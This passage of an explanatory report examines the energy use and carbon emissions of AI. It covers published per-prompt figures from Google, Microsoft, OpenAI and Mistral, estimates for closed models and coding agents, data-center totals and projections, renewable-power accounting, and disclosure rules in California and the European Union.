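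Google and Microsoft both sell AI services and benefit if the public believes that prompts use little energy. No independent party had verified Google's data at publication, and Microsoft's conclusions include a warning against "alarmist claims". But independent work supports the rough size of their figures for short text prompts. Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt using its own assumptions, and other researchers measured 0.21 Wh of GPU energy per query for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the three large models in Microsoft's simulation. No comparable check exists for Gemini's mean energy per prompt.

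### OpenAI and Mistral

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh and about 0.3 mL of water. He didn't explain how the company calculated either number or what each included. The energy figure is plausible next to the others, but it adds little evidence. If "average" means the mean, the figure may also measure something quite different from Google's median.

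A month later, the French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model, done with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environmental agency. A 400-token answer from Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, caused 1.14 g of CO2e emissions and consumed 45 mL of water. These per-answer figures exclude training, according to *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026).

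| Service or model | Published figure | Kind of average | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 0.24 Wh, 0.03 g, 0.26 mL | Mean of the model that serves the median prompt | Machines, idle capacity, overhead; hardware manufacture for carbon |
| Large open models (Microsoft) | 0.31 Wh | Median of simulated queries | Servers and overhead |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 0.34 Wh, 0.3 mL | "Average" | Not stated |
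| Le Chat (Mistral) | 1.14 g, 45 mL | One answer of 400 tokens | Life cycle, without training |

Mistral's carbon figure is about 35 times Google's market-based total and 12 times its location-based one. Unlike Google, Mistral specified the length of the answer. But it reported emissions and water rather than energy, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from higher energy use and how much from Mistral's wider accounting boundary.

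### Estimating closed models from open ones

Researchers can run an open model on their own hardware and measure its energy use, but they can't do this with the closed models that most people use. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating the energy use of closed models. The group first measured more than 20 open models in over 2,400 test runs, varying the hardware and the batch size. Llopis-Garcia explains that the group then matched each closed model to the five most similar open ones and used the closed model's published speed to infer its batch size. It used the open models' measurements to estimate the closed model's energy per token.

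The group found that the energy used for the same task can differ by a factor of more than 30 depending on the model. Price was a poor guide to energy use, since the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy in about one comparison in five. For the same model, a typical agentic session, in which the model carries out a task in many steps, used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy agentic session used more than 100 times as much.

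The inference from speed is the weak point, because two services can be equally fast on quite different hardware. Llopis-Garcia puts CLEER's combined uncertainty at up to 62% above the central estimate. Gemini also runs on Google's own chips, which outsiders cannot meter, so the group anchored its Gemini estimates to Google's published figure. CLEER therefore cannot be used to check that figure.

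The carbon results from Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* depend heavily on its default carbon intensity of 640 g per kWh, which is for on-site gas generation and is almost seven times the market-based figure that Google uses. The default PUE is 1.45, and users can change both settings.

### Agents

An AI agent turns one request into many model calls. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them, runs tests and reacts to the results, and each step sends the accumulated text back to the model. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review from November, describes the energy use of such systems as "largely unexplored".

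Luo and colleagues made the most complete measurement from 2026, metering a whole server while an agent worked through 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Each task used an average of 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh, excluding data-center overhead. That is about 35 minutes at the server's average power of 1,406 watts.

Most of the 830 Wh comes from running the agent alone on the server, without batching its requests with others. It used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server did when handling chat requests at full load. Single math problems, also run without batching, used 32 times as much as chat at full load, so the agent's growing context and its pauses to run commands account for only about a factor of two. If batching worked as well for agents as for chat, the same task might take around 26 Wh. That is probably too low, since long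 contexts take up memory and limit how many users a chip can serve at once. Frontier models are also generally much larger than Qwen3.8-27B, so they would tend to use more energy.

The choice of model and machine matters just as much. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a small model on a consumer device used about 3 Wh per failed attempt at a task from the same collection. The model solved only 18.8% of the tasks, so if its successful attempts used about as much energy as its failures, it used roughly 16 Wh per solved task, including the failed attempts. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* suggests measuring energy per successful task instead of per token, which would at least make such comparisons fairer.

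The best evidence on commercial agents combines exact token counts with estimates of energy use. For The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in August 2026, Zeke Hausfather, a climate researcher at the payments company Stripe, analyzed eight weeks of his own logs from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated that they took 170 kWh in total, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. This is about 150 Wh per prompt, some 600 times Google's median for Gemini. CLEER's ratio of 27 is much smaller, mainly because it compares whole sessions on the same model, while Hausfather compared a heavy user's prompts on a frontier model with a typical chatbot question.

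Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, had estimated 41 Wh for his own. Hausfather's sessions processed far more tokens, around 10 million compared with Couch's 592,000. Per million tokens, the estimates are similar, at about 60 Wh and 69 Wh. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would provide, because one of the three sets of conversion factors Hausfather used was Couch's.

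The largest uncertainty concerns cached tokens, text that the model has already processed and reads again at each step. They made up 96% of the tokens in Hausfather's logs. Couch estimated energy use per token by scaling up Epoch AI's estimate for a typical query, using the ratios between Anthropic's prices. *WFDB-x* (2026), which applied the same method to its own AI-assisted programming, reports that this gives 39 Wh per million cached tokens, 390 Wh per million fresh input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. At those rates, cached tokens would account for roughly 120 of about 190 kWh in Hausfather's logs.

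Prices may not track energy use that closely, and other evidence on cached tokens conflicts. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) measured the GPU energy use of coding agents and found that output tokens accounted for most of the energy in each turn, which would support the lower end of Hausfather's range. But Llopis-Garcia counts a cached token as 5% of an output token, compared with 2% in Couch's figures, which would raise the total. Anthropic has not published per-token energy figures, which could resolve the question for its own models.

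## Data-center totals and the rules on disclosing them

AI companies publish so little about individual models that some researchers have started from the electricity use of whole data centers instead. That total includes the failed experiments, idle machines and heavy prompts that a per-prompt median leaves out, but it also includes email, online shopping and anything else that runs on the same servers.

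### The Harvard study

In November 2026, *Nature Sustainability* published a Harvard study of 403 US hyperscale facilities, the largest class of data center. The researchers estimated that these facilities used 82 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025, about 1.8% of US consumption. Generating that electricity emitted about 25.7 million metric tons of CO2.

Dominici (2026), the study's senior author, describes the method in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*. No public list of these facilities exists, so the team compiled its own and checked every site against satellite images. The researchers couldn't see how hard each facility was running, so they modeled a range of loads, which gave 68 to 99 TWh. They then used federal power plant data to assign each facility the emissions rate of its regional grid, which gave a location-based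 estimate of 21 to 31 million tons.

Fossil fuels supplied about 54% of the electricity used by U.S. data centers. Virginia's 142 data centers use about 21 TWh. A kilowatt-hour in Wyoming produced more than twice as much carbon as one in Oregon. Data centers' electricity averaged 314 grams of CO2 per kWh, slightly below the national average of 348, according to EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026).

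An earlier preprint from the same group reached the opposite conclusion on that point. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) attributed 105 million tons of CO2e to 2,132 data centers of all sizes, with a carbon intensity 48% above the national average. The larger number of buildings explains a factor of roughly 2.5 between the two totals, and the higher carbon intensity explains the remaining factor of about 1.6. Smaller data centers may be on dirtier grids, but the difference in carbon intensity is large enough to suggest that the method changed too.

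Some of the comparisons in the press need care. The comparison with Denmark, which emitted 25.57 million tons of CO2 in 2024, is sound. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, an Associated Press report by Borenstein and McDermott (2026), quotes Dominici as also equating the emissions with those of a state like Michigan, but Michigan emits several times as much as the data centers. In her own article, she compares the facilities' electricity use with Michigan's, and only the upper estimate comes close. Dominici also told the reporters that the emissions estimate was two to three times what previous studies had shown. The last peer-reviewed figure, 10.5 million tons, used data from 2018, so much of the increase probably comes from growth in the industry.

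The researchers could not separate AI from other computing, and their list omits some hyperscale facilities, so AI's actual emissions in the United States could be higher or lower than 25.7 million tons.

### Projections to 2030 and 2035

The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of global electricity demand. According to Enlit, an energy-industry news service, the agency expects data centers that focus on AI to use 465 TWh of that, about half the total and three times their current level.

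| Data centers | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | about 155 TWh | 465 TWh |
| All others | about 330 TWh | 485 TWh |
| Total | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |

AI-focused facilities therefore account for about a third of data-center electricity use now and two thirds of its expected growth. The figures are grouped by type of building, so AI work in a conventional data center counts under "all others". The IEA assumes that supply-chain shortages will slow construction in the near term, and warns that the outlook depends on financing and how well AI does commercially.

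*Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), a report by the research firm BloombergNEF that Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned, projects that data centers will use 2,354 TWh by 2035, or 7% of global electricity demand. Reaching that level from the IEA's 2030 figure would take growth of about 20% a year, compared with the 14% the IEA expects until 2030. The two forecasts may also count different facilities. BloombergNEF describes its figure as almost four times the present level, which implies a starting point of at least 590 TWh, a fifth above the IEA's total for 2025.

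Long-range forecasts of data-center demand change quickly. In July 2026 BloombergNEF raised its projection of US demand in 2035 to 194 gigawatts, 83% above its December 2025 forecast, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). In the same month Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reported that a BloombergNEF model based on chips projects demand above 194 gigawatts by 2033.

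A Cornell University team estimated that the US buildout for AI alone could add annual emissions equal to those of 5 to 10 million cars by the end of the decade (Marshall, 2025, *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom*). At about 4.6 tons per car, that is 23 to 46 million tons a year, at least close to what the Harvard team found for all computing at the largest sites.

### Will efficiency contain the growth?

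Some computer scientists argue that better technology will keep the total in check. Their argument needs three premises:

1. The energy needed for a given task will keep falling quickly.
2. The number and size of the tasks will grow more slowly than that.
3. Companies will take the savings as lower electricity use instead of selling more computing.

The 2010s are the best precedent for data centers doing far more work with little more electricity. In 2020, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that the work done in the world's data centers grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by 6%. Much of the saving came from moving work out of small, inefficient server rooms into hyperscale facilities, which companies can do only once.

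Patterson and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in 2022, predicting that the carbon footprint of training would plateau and then shrink by 2030 if the whole field adopted four practices: efficient model designs, specialized chips, well-run cloud data centers and sites with clean electricity. They calculated that together these practices could cut the energy used for training up to a hundredfold and emissions up to a thousandfold. As evidence, they pointed out that machine learning had stayed below 15% of Google's energy use for three years. But Google's electricity use grew by about half between 2019 and 2021, so the amount used for machine learning would have grown even if its share had stayed constant.

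The energy used by the largest training runs has not leveled off since. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 used about 1.3 GWh, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, five years later, is about 240 times higher. One run can't disprove a forecast for the whole field that extends to 2030. But the forecast's condition is already not being met, because Grok 4 was trained on gas power and many new data centers will also run on gas.

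There is good evidence that the energy used per AI task is falling quickly. The IEA reports that it has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, which is in line with Google's 33-fold gain for its median prompt. Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025, according to the IEA figure cited in Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. If each task took a tenth of the energy and total use still rose by half, the number of tasks must have grown about fifteenfold. This estimate is rough because the tenfold gain may not apply to training, but it shows how far growth in use can outpace gains in efficiency.

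Part of that growth comes from larger tasks. The IEA attributes the surge to video generation, reasoning and agents. In Microsoft's simulation, a long reasoning answer used about 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Cheaper tasks also make new uses affordable, which economists call the rebound effect.

Data-center construction is the strongest evidence against the third premise. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, five technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, largely on data centers, and will raise their spending by 75% in 2026. That exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production, as Kauf (2026) noted in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency. A company that owns billions of dollars' worth of chips has a strong incentive to keep using them. Efficiency gains have kept data centers' total electricity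 use much lower than it would otherwise be, but the IEA still expects it to double by 2030.

### Small prompts, large totals

Data-center totals can be this large even if a prompt uses only a third of a watt-hour, because ordinary chat accounts for little of the electricity. At Microsoft's estimate of 0.7 GWh per billion queries, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025 would come to about 0.64 TWh a year, or 0.4% of the electricity that AI-focused data centers used in 2025. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the share would be only 4%.

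It would take about 600 billion ordinary text prompts a day, more than 70 for every person on earth, to use all 155 TWh. Text prompts can't plausibly account for all of it, so the rest must go to training and the experiments behind it, agents, images and video, the systems that rank posts and advertisements, and machines on standby. Nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day can fairly conclude that their own use is trivial, but they can't judge the industry's growth from the figure for one question.

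### Does buying clean power cancel the emissions?

Cloud companies usually respond to concerns about emissions by saying that they buy clean electricity. Computing's *Built at any cost* reports that all three major providers claim to match 100% of their consumption with renewable energy, and that Google records higher market-based emissions than Amazon or Microsoft even though its physical footprint is a fraction of theirs. A ranking by market-based emissions depends more on what energy each company has bought than on how much electricity it uses.

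Whether buying renewable power reduces emissions depends partly on whether the purchase adds new supply. A company that buys certificates from a wind farm that was already running gains the right to claim that power, but the grid emits as much as before. Location also matters, since wind power in Texas cannot supply a data center in Virginia because the two are on separate grids.

Timing is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a data center draws a constant 100 megawatts, or 2,400 MWh a day, and its owner pays for a new solar farm on the same grid that produces 240 megawatts for ten hours a day. Over the year the purchase matches consumption, so market-based emissions are zero. But the data center can use only 1,000 MWh of the farm's daily output as it is generated. It takes the other 1,400 MWh from the grid during the other 14 hours. At 0.4 kilograms per kWh, generating that electricity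 emits 560 tons a day.

Other customers use the surplus solar power at midday, and if it replaces gas power, it may avoid as many emissions as the data center causes at night. It avoids far less on a grid that already has plenty of solar power at noon. Google reported that in 2024 it matched all of its annual electricity use with clean-energy purchases, but only 66% of it hour by hour on the grids where it operates.

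The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is revising its Scope 2 rules, which let companies match clean power purchases to their electricity use over a whole year and across a wide area. In October 2025 it proposed that market-based claims should count only clean power generated in the same hour the company uses electricity, and from a grid that can deliver it. This would fix the mismatches of time and place, but it doesn't require the supply to be new, so a company could still claim power from an old dam nearby. The final standard was scheduled for 2027. Amazon and Meta belong to a group that prefers to credit companies for the emissions their purchases avoid, regardless of location.

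### Gas plants at data centers

Waiting for a grid connection can delay a data center for years, and many developers now plan their own gas plants. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) estimates that building and running every gas plant announced alongside US data centers would add emissions equal to 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. That would be roughly 140 to 150 million tons a year, more than five times the Harvard figure. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because developers often cancel projects. Bloomberg Philanthropies, which campaigns for clean energy, funds BloombergNEF's work on this subject. Feldscher (2026), in *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers*, also reports that hundreds of planned sites could emit hundreds of millions of tons in the coming years.

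The advocacy group Climate Action Against Disinformation says that the biggest technology companies' electricity consumption rose by 240% between 2022 and 2025. That would be about 50% a year. Google's reported consumption grew at less than half that rate between 2022 and 2024, so the claim needs checking against each company's data.

Developers describe many of the gas plants as temporary, for use only until the data centers are connected to the grid. BloombergNEF doubts this, because a plant that is already paid for may be cheaper to keep running. The industry also argues more broadly that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes. Caleb Max, president of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, told Borenstein and McDermott that AI would solve data centers' energy problems and that fears about their consumption "may be overblown". Al Gore, who is less worried than many climate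 advocates, cited an estimate by the economist Nicholas Stern that advanced AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 6 to 9% by 2030.

Savings on that scale would outweigh the emissions of all the data centers in these projections combined. But they depend on other industries adopting the tools, and the IEA finds that the energy sector is struggling to do so. Under the 2021 Stanford equation, the savings would count as a benefit of particular uses, but the data centers' emissions should still be included.

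A company that burns gas in its own turbines records the emissions under Scope 1, where renewable certificates cannot cancel them. If a contractor owns the turbines and sells the electricity to the data center, the same emissions fall under Scope 2.

### What AI companies disclose

Five years after the Stanford report recommended that companies publish energy and carbon figures, most still don't. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, assessed 13 companies in December 2025. Ten disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, including energy use, carbon emissions and water use. The ten included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Mistral and xAI. Google and Mistral had published environmental figures for prompts a few months earlier, but the index scores what a company discloses about its current flagship model.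 Google's figure covers a mixture of models, and Mistral's covers a model from 2024.

As of August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published its company-wide emissions. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta publish theirs every year but don't separate AI from the rest of their business.

At the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union launched a voluntary pledge for companies and countries to run data centers on clean power and share information about the centers' environmental effects.

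### California's SB 253

California has gone further with SB 253, a 2023 law that requires US companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to report their emissions every year. Scope 1 and 2 reports were due by August 10, 2026, and Scope 3 reports were to follow in 2027. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, arguing that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. In November 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit let Scope 1 and 2 reporting proceed but halted enforcement of Scope 3.

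The part that the court halted matters most for AI. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which the law follows, emissions from rented computing usually belong in the developer's Scope 3. They count as Scope 2 only if the developer controls the equipment, for example by running its own servers in rented space. Computing describes the same effect at Oracle, whose Scope 2 emissions look low because much of its infrastructure is in data centers that its rivals operate.

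OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and earn far more than $1 billion a year, so the law covers them. But a developer that rents nearly all its computing could report only the electricity for its offices and a few machines, and still comply fully. The cloud company has to report the electricity for the rented machines, but in a single total for all its customers. A developer with its own data centers must report their electricity itself, so two developers with equal footprints can file very different numbers.

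The lack of published figures in August doesn't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed with the state. For the first year, California's regulator let companies that had not been collecting emissions data meet the deadline by submitting a statement saying so instead of a figure.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union regulates models and data centers separately. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They may base an estimate on the computing used. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Developers give this documentation to regulators on request but need not publish it. Open models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

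The Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report each year on energy and water use, waste heat and renewable energy. The public can see only aggregate results.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 253 | Companies with revenue above $1 billion | Scope 1 and 2 emissions; Scope 3 on hold | The public |
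| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Energy consumption of each model | Regulators, on request |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centers of 500 kilowatts or more | Energy, water, waste heat, renewables | Regulators; the public in aggregate |

The European rules cover individual models and individual data centers, which California's law does not, but they largely keep both sets of figures from the public. They also don't require data-center operators to report which models they run, and developers' documentation focuses on training, so neither source gives the energy that a particular model uses after deployment.
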